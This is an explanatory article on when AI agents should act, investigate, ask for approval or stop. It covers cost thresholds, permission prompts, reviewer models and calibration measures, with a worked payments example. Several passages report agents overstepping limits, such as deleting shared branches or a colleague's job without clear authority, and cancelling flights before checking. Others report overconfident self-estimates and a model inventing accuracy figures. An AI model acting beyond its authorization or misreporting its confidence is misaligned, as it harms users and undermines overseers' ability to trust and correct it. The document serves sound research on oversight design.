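# Treating uncertainty as risk when routing AI agent actions and approvals

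## What an agent can do when it is unsure

An AI agent is a software system that carries out tasks by acting on its surroundings, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text. The definition in the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* covers systems that sense and change a physical or virtual environment with some autonomy, and that use tools when the goal requires them. Most current agents combine a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, with ordinary software that turns the model's output into actions such as sending an email, deleting a file or transferring money. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion report to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, identify this ability to act as the one important difference from earlier generative AI.

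Routing an agent's action means deciding, before it takes effect, whether to execute it, return it to the agent for more information, send it to a person for a decision, or block it. An agent that never checks with anyone will eventually delete or pay something it should have left alone, but one that checks every action gives the person back the work they wanted to delegate.

Here, an agent is unsure when the information in the system does not settle whether an action is safe and permitted. The model's output may or may not express doubt.

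### Tool calls, prompts and approvals

A tool is ordinary software that the agent may use, such as a search function, a payment system or a file manager. A tool call is a structured request to run that software with particular settings. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a test of when agents check with their users, includes the call `remove_file(path="Downloads/preview.png", mode="trash")`. The user has asked the agent to clean up generated files in the Downloads folder, and this call moves a thumbnail to the Trash, where it can be recovered for 30 days. If the last setting were permanent deletion, the thumbnail could not be recovered, even though the user's request would be the same.

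Tools differ in how much damage they can do. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into lookup tools, which only read; verify tools, which check a condition; and commit tools, which change something. Of the 541 tools in its 42 simulated environments, 176 were commit tools. Commit tools pose most of the danger, although reading private material is also risky.

A permission prompt pauses an agent before a tool call until a person approves or rejects the call. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a Manual mode that shows these prompts before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's documentation. In its auto mode, a second model reviews actions in the person's place. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on several paid plans since 14 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude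 Code*.

An agent's designers decide how much an approval covers. In auto mode, a user who writes that the agent "can force-push" (overwrite the saved history of a code project) has not authorized a force-push, because the message does not name the branch. Once the user names the branch, the approval covers one force-push, and the next needs a new approval unless the user has granted standing permission.

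### Act, look, ask or stop

Acting can be reasonable even when the agent is unsure. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), which covers agents that operate computers and robots, ties the choice to consequences as well as confidence, so a slightly uncertain action may be worth trying if the agent can reverse it, but the same doubt may be unacceptable if it can't. Moving the thumbnail to the Trash is reversible.

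Looking means using read-only tools to settle the doubt before changing anything. Liu and colleagues describe a travel agent told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Leading models cancelled the flight before discovering that no suitable seat existed and telling the user. If they had checked availability first, the user could have kept the original ticket. The agent should not keep checking indefinitely, though. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose one limited verification step, after which the agent either continues or hands the matter over.

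An unsure agent can ask for a fact ("Which of the two final_report.pdf files do you mean?") or for permission ("May I permanently delete this file?"). Pochampally tested what happens when the reply is always a plain yes. The agent went ahead after 117 of 120 simple permission questions but after only a third of questions about timing, since "yes" doesn't answer "now or tonight?". A prompt with only an approve button therefore works for requests for permission but not for requests for a fact. Escalation means passing a decision to a person, or to another reviewer with more authority, before the action runs. Over-escalation means asking about actions for which the burden of review outweighs its benefit.

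An agent can also keep searching for information while it waits for a human to answer a question. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) works out the best policy for an agent that needs one missing piece of information and can either search for it or ask a busy human. If the penalty for asking is small, the agent should ask immediately and keep searching while it waits. If the penalty is large, the agent should search for longer than it would with a question already pending, because finding the answer before asking avoids the penalty.

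Stopping means leaving the action undone and reporting that. It fits cases where no available tool can do the job, the request is harmful, or nobody answers. The agent also has to stop in time. The travel agent stopped one step too late, and Liu and colleagues give no credit for that. They also give none to an agent that halts halfway without saying so, because the user can't tell what has been done.

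### Facts, wishes and the agent's own judgement

An agent can be unsure about the facts, such as whether a database is a private test copy or one that other teams depend on. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists mistaking a shared resource for a test resource among the ways agents do damage without ill intent. The answer exists somewhere in the system, so the natural response is to look for it.

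An agent can also be unsure about what the user wants and what they have the authority to order. In one entry adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, some on the user's own machine and others on a server that colleagues share. The agent listed the branches on the server, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete the matches. The user may have meant only the local ones. The agent could not have settled this by searching the server, because only the user knew which branches they meant.

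A user can want something done without having the authority to approve it. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the running job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user clearly wanted a job cancelled, but the one the agent chose might have belonged to a colleague, in which case the user's request would not have been enough to authorize the deletion. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian give an example from payroll, where "give Sarah a bonus" leaves open which Sarah, how much and why. They call this a specification gap, which the agent should resolve by asking specifically for the missing details. They reserve the term authority gap for a step that creates a binding commitment or a high-impact change that nobody has explicitly approved. There the agent should state the consequences and wait for a yes. Even a request for a bonus that includes every detail could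 have an authority gap. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) describes what happens when an agent guesses instead of asking, and the usual errors are choosing the wrong tool or using the right tool with the wrong settings.

The remaining doubt concerns the agent's own judgement. A model can have the facts and a clear request and still weigh them badly. In Pochampally's experiments, ten models judged 48 scenarios in five equivalent formats, and changing only the format moved the share of cases in which a model chose to act by up to 52.5 percentage points (4.2 for the steadiest model, Claude Opus 4.8). Every model also asked less often when it had to do the task with tools than when it judged a described action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of cases when judging and 4.2% when using tools. The two settings differed in several ways, including that the tool version never mentioned permission, so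 the experiment does not isolate a cause. But it shows that a model's verdict on a hypothetical action is poor evidence of what the model will do.

When Pochampally gave three of the models a written rule that determined the right choice, they followed it with 97.3% to 100% accuracy. Much of the models' unsteadiness thus seems to come from requests that don't make clear what is permitted. People disagree about those requests too. The three human annotators were unanimous on 79 of the benchmark's 156 scenarios and reached no majority on seven.

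### Known odds and unknown odds

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for chances that people can measure and "uncertainty" for chances that they cannot. A fire insurer faces risk because it does not know which house will burn but knows roughly how many in ten thousand will. Uncertainty arises when a situation is so unusual that there is no group of similar cases to count. An agent faces something close to risk when it pays a supplier it has paid hundreds of times, and something close to uncertainty when it makes a one-off change to the structure of a company's main database.

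Knight conceded that someone facing a single case behaves the same way under risk and uncertainty, because they turn their opinion into a rough proportion of successes and treat it like any other probability. He also allowed that the distinction is not absolute, since one person's judgements show some regularity when grouped. Agents' decisions should be easier to group than people's, because agents repeat the same type of decision many times and software can log every one. But a new model version or tool can make last month's log a bad guide.

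Treating uncertainty as risk means taking Knight's step deliberately. When nobody knows how likely an action is to do harm, the routing rule assigns it a working estimate above zero and puts it through the same comparison as an action with known odds. Security engineers have a related principle that a system should fail closed, meaning that it denies access when a check breaks. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) counts this principle among the established foundations of permission systems. Claude Code fails closed in one situation, denying an action if the server that reviews it returns no verdict, for instance because the check timed out. Treating uncertainty as risk is less strict, because a modest estimate of harm may still let a minor, reversible action through.

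Agents commonly go ahead when they are unsure, a habit that Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian call compliance bias and trace to the way developers score agents. On many benchmarks, an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number earns the same credit as one that checked, and checking uses up some of the agent's permitted steps. In Knight's terms, an agent with this bias treats unknown odds of a mistake as zero. Zero is the one estimate that guarantees nobody will review the action, though any other figure would also be a guess.

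If the user has said nothing about permission, a default rule applies unless the parties agree to replace it. For example, Claude Code's starting mode applies until the user picks another. Designers can set a default to what most people would have chosen, or they can use a penalty default, an idea from contract law, which is set to something one party does not want so that this party speaks up.

### Misses and false alarms

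A routing rule can fail in two directions.

| | The action runs | The rule blocks the action or sends it for review |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful or unauthorised action** | Miss | Correct intervention |
| **Harmless, authorised action** | Correct go-ahead | False alarm |

Sending a harmful action for review prevents the harm only if the reviewer stops it. If the reviewer approves it, the action runs and counts as a miss. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions reaching a reviewer that the reviewer stops. If the reviewer stops eight out of ten, the catch rate is 80% and the other two are misses.

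Engineers often report the same errors as rates. Anthropic defines the false-negative rate as the fraction of dangerous actions that get through, and the false-positive rate as the fraction of benign actions that its reviewing model blocks. These rates are easy to misread because they have different denominators. Suppose a rule with a false-positive rate of 1% is applied to 10,000 benign actions and five dangerous ones. It raises 100 false alarms and catches at most five dangerous actions. Each alarm takes up someone's time, and a long run of them makes people less attentive (alert fatigue).

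Unreviewed harmful actions and false alarms need to be measured together, because an agent that asks about everything leaves no harmful action unreviewed but raises a false alarm on every harmless one. Liu and colleagues designed a test that accounts for both errors. Each task comes in two versions that differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and hold back in the other. The agent scores only if it gets both right, so one that always acts or always refuses earns zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 of the models scored below 50%.

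Models also differ in which mistake they make more often. In Pochampally's comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 54.8% of the cases where most annotators would have held back, and held back in 19.4% of those where most would have acted. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite acted in 20.2% of the first group and held back in 29.0% of the second. The annotators were three computer-science students, so their judgments are weak evidence of what users want, but the difference between the models is large. Which model is preferable depends on whether wrongly acting or needlessly holding back does more harm.

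### A payments example

The example used from here on is invented. An agent in a company's accounts department makes 1,000 payments a day, of three types.

| Type of payment | Payments per day | Chance that a payment is harmful | Harmful payments per day, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 0.1% | 0.9 |
| Unusual | 90 | 3% | 2.7 |
| To a new payee | 10 | 30% | 3.0 |

A payment is harmful if it goes to the wrong account, settles a fraudulent invoice or exceeds what the company has authorised. Each harmful payment costs the company $1,000. Having a person review a payment before it goes out costs $5, whether or not anything is wrong with it.

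On an average day, 6.6 payments are harmful and 993.4 are fine. Nearly half of the harmful ones are among the ten payments to new payees, and a reviewer who checked all ten would see about seven false alarms a day. The 900 routine payments include almost one harmful payment a day.

This company knows the percentages, so it faces risk in Knight's sense. It would face uncertainty if the agent had to pay a supplier in a country where the company had never done business, because it would have no earlier payments to estimate the odds from.

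## Setting the point at which the agent asks

An agent that can either act or ask should compare what each choice is likely to cost. Let *p* be the probability that the action is harmful, *H* the cost of the harm and *c* the cost of a review. If the agent acts, the expected cost is *p* × *H*, because over many similar actions a share *p* of them will cost *H* each. If it asks a reliable reviewer, who stops every harmful action and approves the rest, the cost is *c* however the action would have turned out. Asking is cheaper when

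*p* × *H* > *c*, which is the same as *p* > *c* / *H*.

So the threshold is the cost of a review divided by the cost of the harm. In the payments example it is $5 / $1,000, or 0.5%.

The probability of harm at which the agent should ask is lower than one might expect. Seven in ten payments to new payees are fine, so an agent that asked only when a payment was probably harmful would never ask. It would make the most likely guess about each payment, and the company would still lose $6,600 a day.

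*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same threshold but expresses it as the confidence an agent needs before it acts, 1 − *c* / *H*. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the agent should act only when it is at least 75% sure of being right. A harmful payment costs 200 times as much as a review, so the payments agent has to be at least 99.5% sure. The formula assumes accurate estimates of *p*, and a consistent bias in either direction raises the expected cost.

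### One day of payments

The expected harm is $1 for the average routine payment (0.1% of $1,000), $30 for the average unusual payment and $300 for the average payment to a new payee. A $5 review is therefore worthwhile for unusual payments and payments to new payees, but not for routine payments.

| Payments the agent asks about | Reviews per day | Cost of reviews | Cost of harm | Total per day |
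|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $0 | $6,600 | $6,600 |
| New payees | 10 | $50 | $3,600 | $3,650 |
| New payees and unusual payments | 100 | $500 | $900 | $1,400 |
| All | 1,000 | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 |

The cheapest rule still lets through almost one harmful payment a day. The company could catch it by reviewing the 900 routine payments too, but it would spend $4,500 to prevent $900 of harm.

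The company needs only a rough estimate of what a review costs, because the best rule is to review the same 100 payments if the cost is anywhere from $1 to $30. The agent should ask about every payment if a review costs less than $1, only about payments to new payees if it costs between $30 and $300, and about none if it costs more than $300.

*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in simulations of a different task, in which a cheap AI judge and an expensive human reviewer test whether a whole batch of items meets a quality standard. The method relied almost entirely on people when human review was cheap and almost entirely on the AI when human review was very expensive. In between, having people check only some of the AI's judgements cost up to 36% less than the cheaper of the two extremes, and up to 39% less when the test had to be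 stricter.

### Chow's rule and learning to defer

The threshold comes from pattern recognition. C. K. Chow worked it out in papers of 1957 and 1970, starting with machines that recognise written characters. Such a machine can name the character or use a "reject option" and make no decision. In *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (1970), Hellman and Raviv summarise his rule, which is to reject whenever the probability of error exceeds a limit set by how bad an error is relative to a rejection. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow also showed how to calculate a system's error rate from the share of cases it rejects at each threshold. This would be useful for agents, because it is easier to record when an agent asks than when it makes a mistake, but the calculation is only as accurate as the probabilities it relies on.

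The costs can differ from case to case. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a general form of Chow's rule, in which the system rejects whenever the expected loss is at least the cost of rejecting. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets that cost vary by case. If reviewing a payment at night cost $50 because someone had to be woken up, the threshold at night would be 5%. The agent would then ask about new payees and let unusual payments through.

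When there are only two possible answers, Chow's rule has two thresholds and rejects cases that fall between them. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which a rejection has a loss of 0.2 and an error has a loss of 1. The system answers yes if the probability of yes is above 80%, answers no if it is below 20%, and rejects in between. An agent that can block payments on its own has a similar band. Suppose that blocking a legitimate payment costs $50 in late fees and apologies. Blocking without asking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × $50, which is less than the $5 review once *p* exceeds 90%. The agent should pay below 0.5%, ask between 0.5% and 90%, and block above 90%.

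The same paper points out that the system only has to determine which side of a threshold the probability is on. At a rejection cost of 0.2, it makes no difference whether the probability of yes is 88% or 96%. Likewise, someone who can't say whether a payment has a 5% or a 40% chance of being harmful can still be certain that the agent should ask.

Chow's rule sets a penalty for rejecting a case without considering who will then handle it. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed "learning to defer", in which a model learns which cases to pass to a person based partly on how well that person would do on them. Their example is a model that screens for skin cancer and is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should classify these cases itself, even when its confidence is low. They prove that learning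 to defer reduces to the ordinary reject option when the person's loss is the same on every case, as it is for a reviewer who never errs.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that a model whose only aim is to avoid errors should defer when its best answer is less likely to be right than the expert's. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, also accounts for the cost of the handover. A small model that can either answer or pass the task to a stronger model should pass it on when its confidence is below *q* − *c* / *H*, where *q* is the stronger model's chance of being right. If the reviewer is always right, *q* is 1 and the formula matches the one DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju use. Human reviewers miss more as requests pile up, so *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the best threshold depend on the reviewer's load.

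### Whether language models keep to a threshold

A language model with no explicit threshold still behaves as if it had one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models cases from records of hotel bookings, loan applications, Wikipedia comments and film ratings. Each case came with a statement of how accurate a simple statistical rule was on cases of that kind. The model made a prediction, then either implemented it or escalated. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-9B escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was about 54%, whereas GPT-5-nano did so at about 91%. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

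The researchers then told two of the models that the penalty for a wrong answer was four times that for an escalation. With this ratio and more reasoning, GPT-5-mini's share of penalty-minimising choices rose from 64.7% to 87.1%, and Qwen3.5-9B's from 62.0% to 78.8%. For Qwen3.5-9B, neither the penalties nor the extra reasoning helped much alone. After training on worked examples of the calculation, it chose correctly in almost every case, including those from a domain left out of the training. Without the accuracy figures, its score fell to about 84% because it used made-up ones instead.

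Newer models may do this calculation more reliably, but it is only one division and one comparison, so designers have little reason to leave it to a model. Ordinary software can store the costs and apply the threshold, so only the estimate of *p* has to come from the model or from past records.

### Looking before asking

Suppose that the payments agent meets a payment it cannot classify. From the details available, there is a 90% chance that the payment is routine and a 10% chance that it is going to a new payee. The probability of harm is

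0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.09%.

This is above the 0.5% threshold, so the agent asks. Acting would cost $30.90 on average, while asking costs $5. The 10% estimate could be quite wrong without changing the decision, because the agent would ask at any chance above about 1.3% that the payee is new.

Now suppose that the agent can search the supplier records for $0.50 and find out for certain which type of payment it is. If the payment is routine, the agent makes it, at an expected cost of $1. If it is to a new payee, the agent asks, which costs $5. The expected cost of searching first is

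$0.50 + 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $5 = $1.90.

The value of information is how much the expected result improves when you learn something before deciding, leaving aside the price of learning it. Here it is $3.60, because asking at once costs $5 and the agent would pay $1.40 on average if the search were free. The search is worth buying at any price below $3.60. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to Dennis Lindley in 1956 and Ronald Howard in 1966, and treats an agent's decision to interrupt its user as a special case.

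The search leaves the payment's estimated risk unchanged on average. Nine times in ten the estimate falls to 0.1% and one time in ten it rises to 30%, which averages out at the original 3.09%. The search helps because 0.1% and 30% are on opposite sides of the threshold, so the agent can act in one case and ask in the other. Shaikh makes the same point by comparing this to finance, where an option on a stock has value even if the stock's expected price tomorrow is the same as its price today.

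Information that can't change the decision is therefore worthless to the agent. If the agent knew that a payment was either unusual or to a new payee, spending $0.50 to find out which would be a waste, because it should ask in both cases. Information also loses value quickly as it becomes less reliable. If the supplier records wrongly listed one new payee in ten as an established supplier, searching first would cost $4.85 on average, only $0.15 less than asking at once. Almost all of the increase comes from the rare new payee that the agent pays without review.

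Asking a person is also a way to get information. For the unclassified payment, a reliable reviewer's verdict costs $5 and is worth $30.90, because it removes that much expected harm. The threshold formula is therefore the value-of-information rule for an agent that can ask only one question, "May I do this?"

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that can choose among several questions. For each one, a language model estimates the possible answers and how good the best action would be after each. The agent scores each question by the expected improvement over acting now, minus a penalty for bothering the user. It asks the highest-scoring question and acts once no question scores above zero. They tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, including confidence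 thresholds adjusted separately for each task, in 18 of 20 conditions. A fixed confidence threshold doesn't account for the stakes, and in these tests a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as correctly guessing an animal. The method still needs someone to put a value on each outcome.

Agents also need to know the odds. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, a puzzle with three boxes and one prize. The model could open a box to check it, which reduced the value of the prize, or commit to a guess. It followed the best strategy in 94% of cases when it knew the odds for each box and could reason, in 23% when it could reason but didn't know the odds, and in 20% when it knew the odds but couldn't reason. An agent could hardly have done well at this puzzle without the odds, so the more informative comparison is between 94% and 20%, which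 shows how much reasoning helped once the model had the odds.

When several tasks share one reviewer, searching has another advantage over asking because it leaves the reviewer free for the other tasks, as *When Should AI Agents Ask?* notes.

### Expected cost or worst case

A worst-case rule ignores how likely each possibility is and picks the choice whose worst result is least bad. An agent following this rule would treat the unclassified payment as a payment to a new payee and ask, which is also the choice under the expected-cost rule. But the worst-case agent would never search the records first, because in the worst case the payee turns out to be new and the agent has to ask anyway, for a total of $5.50 instead of the $5 for asking immediately. It therefore spends $5 on every such payment, when searching first would bring the average down to $1.90.

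The difference is larger across the whole day. Because nobody can prove that a routine payment is harmless, the worst result of making one is a $1,000 loss, so the agent asks about all 1,000 payments. That costs $5,000 a day, compared with $1,400 under the 0.5% threshold.

Ding and colleagues measured something similar on factual questions that a model could answer from memory or after a search. Searching every time raised accuracy from 22.6% to 57.8%, but once a penalty for searching was deducted, it scored slightly lower than never searching (0.213 against 0.226). A version that weighed its confidence against the penalty searched 65% of the time and scored 0.293. The researchers set the penalty high, at 35% to 90% of the value of a correct answer, so these results show that always checking first can be worse than never checking, but not how often it is.

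There are good reasons to use the worst-case rule when a single error could destroy the company, as deleting the only copy of the customer database might. Expected cost makes sense when losses average out, as they do for a company that makes 1,000 payments a day and can absorb an occasional bad one. A company that loses its database may not survive to benefit from the average. The threshold formula gives nearly the same answer in this case. If the loss would be $50 million and a review costs $5, the threshold is one in ten million. No one can show that an agent's chance of error is that small, so the agent should always ask.

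Worst-case reasoning is also defensible when no usable odds exist, but designers can first try a range. If every plausible estimate for a payment to an unfamiliar country lies between 1% and 50%, the whole range is above the threshold, so the agent should ask and nobody has to choose a figure. If the range runs from 0.1% to 5%, it includes the threshold, and the agent should look for easily obtained information that narrows it. If there is none, asking is reasonable when a review costs $5, though perhaps not when it takes a specialist all day.

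Harm to third parties is a further reason. The $1,000 in the example is the company's own money. If a mistaken payment came out of a customer's account instead, the company would save on reviews while the customer bore the loss. Including the customer's loss in *H* makes the calculation count the full harm, but the customer still hasn't agreed to the risk. A company may reasonably accept one harmful payment a day at its own expense and refuse to at someone else's.

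The worst-case rule needs a safe choice to fall back on, but withholding a payment can also be disastrous, for instance if it is the premium on the company's fire insurance. Asking usually avoids the problem because a person can approve or refuse the payment. If no one replies, though, both options have a bad worst case, and the agent has no odds to help it choose between them.

### Reversibility, spending limits and forbidden actions

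Designers can combine the threshold with fixed conditions, so that the agent also has to ask before taking an action that is irreversible or costs more than it may spend on its own. If any one condition is enough to require asking, even a confident agent has to ask before exceeding its spending limit.

Being able to reverse a mistake lowers *H* only if someone notices the mistake in time. Suppose recalling a mistaken payment costs the company $50. If someone always notices in time, *H* falls from $1,000 to $50 and the threshold rises to 10%, so unusual payments no longer need review. If someone notices only half the mistakes in time, *H* is $525 and the threshold is just under 1%, so unusual payments still need review. The company would have to catch about 88% of mistakes in time before it could stop reviewing unusual payments.

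A rule that the agent must ask before irreversible actions works better if it covers only those that could do serious harm. Nobody can unsend an email, but most emails are harmless and don't need a review.

Solving the threshold formula for the amount gives a spending limit. If a harmful payment loses the whole amount, the agent should ask when *p* × amount > $5. With the probabilities from the example, it should ask about routine payments above $5,000, unusual payments above about $167 and payments to new payees above about $17. A single limit of $5,000 would be far too loose for new payees. Designers also need to limit the daily total, because otherwise an agent could split a large payment into small instalments without asking.

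A list of forbidden actions removes certain decisions from the calculation. The accounts department might rule that the agent may never change a supplier's bank details, however sure it is that the request is genuine. Fraudsters design such requests to look routine, so the agent's estimate of *p* is likely to be lower the better the fraud is. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of case. Forbidding an action is an extreme version of this, with the threshold set to zero. The drawback is that the agent will also refuse requests from suppliers who have changed banks, and someone in the accounts department will have to update their details by hand.

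## Measuring how well the agent judges its own uncertainty

The threshold formula requires a probability of harm, which often comes from the agent itself. A company that relies on the agent's estimates has to know whether they match how often harm occurs.

An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its actual success, so that 90% of the actions it rates 90% sure turn out right. To check this, a designer collects many estimates along with their outcomes, groups similar estimates, and compares each group's average estimate with its actual rate. Plotting one against the other gives a reliability curve, which runs along the diagonal when the agent is calibrated. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each group:

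ECE = sum over groups of (cases in group / all cases) × |average estimate − actual rate|.

Researchers commonly use ten groups of equal width (0–10%, 10–20% and so on).

To be useful, an agent has to give harmful payments higher estimates than harmless ones, as well as have a low ECE. In the payments example, 6.6 of each day's 1,000 payments are harmful. An agent that rated every payment 0.66% likely to be harmful would be perfectly calibrated, but it would ask about all of them because 0.66% is above the 0.5% threshold. The usual measure of how well an agent ranks harmful payments above harmless ones is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful payment gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

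| The agent's estimates | ECE | AUROC | Total cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct odds for each type of payment | 0 | 0.90 | $1,400 |
| 0.66% for every payment | 0 | 0.50 | $5,000 |
| One tenth of the correct odds | 0.006 | 0.90 | $3,650 |

The agent in the last row ranks payments as well as the agent in the first row, but it estimates the chance of harm from unusual payments at 0.3% instead of 3%, so it never asks about them. Its ECE still looks excellent because harm is so rare that the estimates and the actual rates are both close to zero. All its estimates and the threshold fall in the 0–10% group, so the company would notice the problem only if it used much narrower groups around 0.5%.

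Most research measures an agent's confidence that it will succeed, which is an imperfect substitute for the probability of harm. A failed task may do no damage, and an agent can successfully make a payment that nobody authorised.

### Stated confidence, token probabilities and repeated answers

The simplest way to get an estimate is to ask the model for a number from 0 to 100. This works with any model, but *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the number may reflect a style of speaking learned in training more than what the model knows.

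Designers can also estimate confidence from token probabilities. A language model writes in short pieces of text called tokens and computes a probability for each possible next one, so an answer made of likely tokens counts as confident. In a variant called P(True), one of the methods in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), the model judges whether its own answer is true, and the probability of the token for "true" becomes the score. These probabilities aren't available for many commercial models.

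Comparing repeated answers means asking a model the same question several times and treating agreement among its answers as a measure of confidence. Eight runs cost eight times as much as one. A model that makes the same mistake every time will also look certain. An agent can safely repeat its decision about a payment, but repeating the payment itself would send the money again.

The prompt can affect whether stated confidence or token probability works better. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each model's answers fixed and changed only the text that preceded them when reading the token probabilities. When only the question came before the answer, token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.568, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. When the prompt that had produced the answer came before it, they reached 0.757. The better method changed in 8 of 20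 combinations of model and dataset. These were question-answering tests on small open models, so the figures may not carry over to agents. They are still a good reason to measure confidence with the exact prompt the deployed agent will use.

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on long web-research tasks and expert-level questions. Once the agent had finished, its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.85 across five open models. Token probabilities did worse, and agreement among eight runs, which the researchers tried on two of the models, generally did worse too.

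A router can also use the model's internal state instead of its output. *LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compares a small model's internal activations with those recorded during its past successes and failures, and switches to a stronger model if they look more like the failures. With one of the small models tested, this completed 73.7% of a set of computer tasks, about the same as using the strong model throughout (72.9%), at 19% lower cost. The comparison produces a score that ranks situations but isn't a probability, so the researchers set the threshold to hand over a chosen share of tasks. To compare such a score with *c* / *H*, one first has to record how often actions at each score do harm.

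### Implied thresholds and self-estimates

In the escalation experiments by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, each decision took two turns. In the first turn, the model read the case and was told how accurate the simple rule was, for instance that 91% of loan applicants with a credit score above 700 had been successful. It then gave its prediction with one sentence of reasoning. In the second turn, it saw its prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate. Each condition used 250 cases, or 50 when the model reasoned at length.

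The researchers plotted each model's escalation rate against the stated accuracy and fitted a straight line. They took the accuracy at which the line crosses a 50% escalation rate as the model's implied threshold. The thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to more than 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if its predictions were always right.

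A model may escalate rarely because it tolerates errors or because it thinks it makes few. To separate the two, the researchers removed the accuracy statement and compared the model's new escalation rate with its earlier rates at different stated accuracies. If a model escalated 30% of cases without the statement, and had also escalated 30% when told the rule was 85% accurate, they inferred that it believed itself to be 85% accurate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Their average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%.

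The method assumes that removing the statement changes only the model's belief about its accuracy. Some of the curves also rose and fell unevenly, so the individual estimates are rough. But the gaps between the models' self-estimates and their actual accuracy are large. GPT-5-mini looks almost perfectly calibrated on average, with a self-estimate of 80% and an accuracy of 78%. Yet it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 on Wikipedia comments. A company that tested it on a mixture of tasks could miss both errors because they would cancel out. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate, 97%, and still escalated most of its cases, so an agent that escalates often can still be badly overconfident.

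Giving GPT-5-mini only the stated costs raised its share of lower-cost choices by 11 percentage points, and giving it only the extra reasoning raised that share by about 9. Neither change alone improved Qwen3.5-9B's choices. With only the extra reasoning, its predictions became more accurate, but it also escalated less, and the two effects cancelled out.

After training on worked examples, Qwen3.5-9B's score fell from 100% to about 84% when the researchers removed the accuracy statement, and even 84% overstates how well it judges uncertainty. The model made up accuracy figures, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. The tests covered six cost ratios, from 2 to 50. When an error costs twice as much as an escalation, the agent should act if it is at least 50% sure, so any figure between 75% and 85% leads it to act. At ratios of 8 and above, it must be at least 87.5%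 sure, so any of those figures leads it to escalate. The exact accuracy mattered mainly at a ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75%, and there the model was right in only 48% to 68% of cases.

This matters for deployment because real payments don't come with a figure for the agent's accuracy on payments of that kind. Someone reading the log could not tell whether the agent had used a measured figure or invented one, because its written reasoning would look equally careful either way. The company should supply the figure from its own records, and the software around the agent should treat a missing figure as a reason to look further or ask.

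### Predicting success on long tasks

A coding agent may take dozens of steps, and being calibrated at each one is not enough to establish how likely the whole run is to succeed. Suppose an agent is 95% sure of each of ten steps and is right about each one 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets all ten steps right in about 60% of runs. If its errors all fall in the same few runs, it gets all ten right in 95%. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) formalized this argument and found that errors in real agent runs are linked. In their tests, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict outcomes better than a baseline that used only the step number.

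In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict success on 100 difficult programming tasks. For each task, one copy of a model wrote the code and other copies estimated the chance that it would work. Some made their estimates from a partial record of the run, and some from the finished code.

| Model | Average estimate three quarters of the way through | Average estimate after finishing | Actual success |
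|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17% | 61% | 27% |

The models' estimates fell partway through by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the drop is not a useful warning. Estimates made after finishing had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58, barely better than guessing. Estimates made before any code existed were slightly better, at 0.53 to 0.64, although the difference could be chance.

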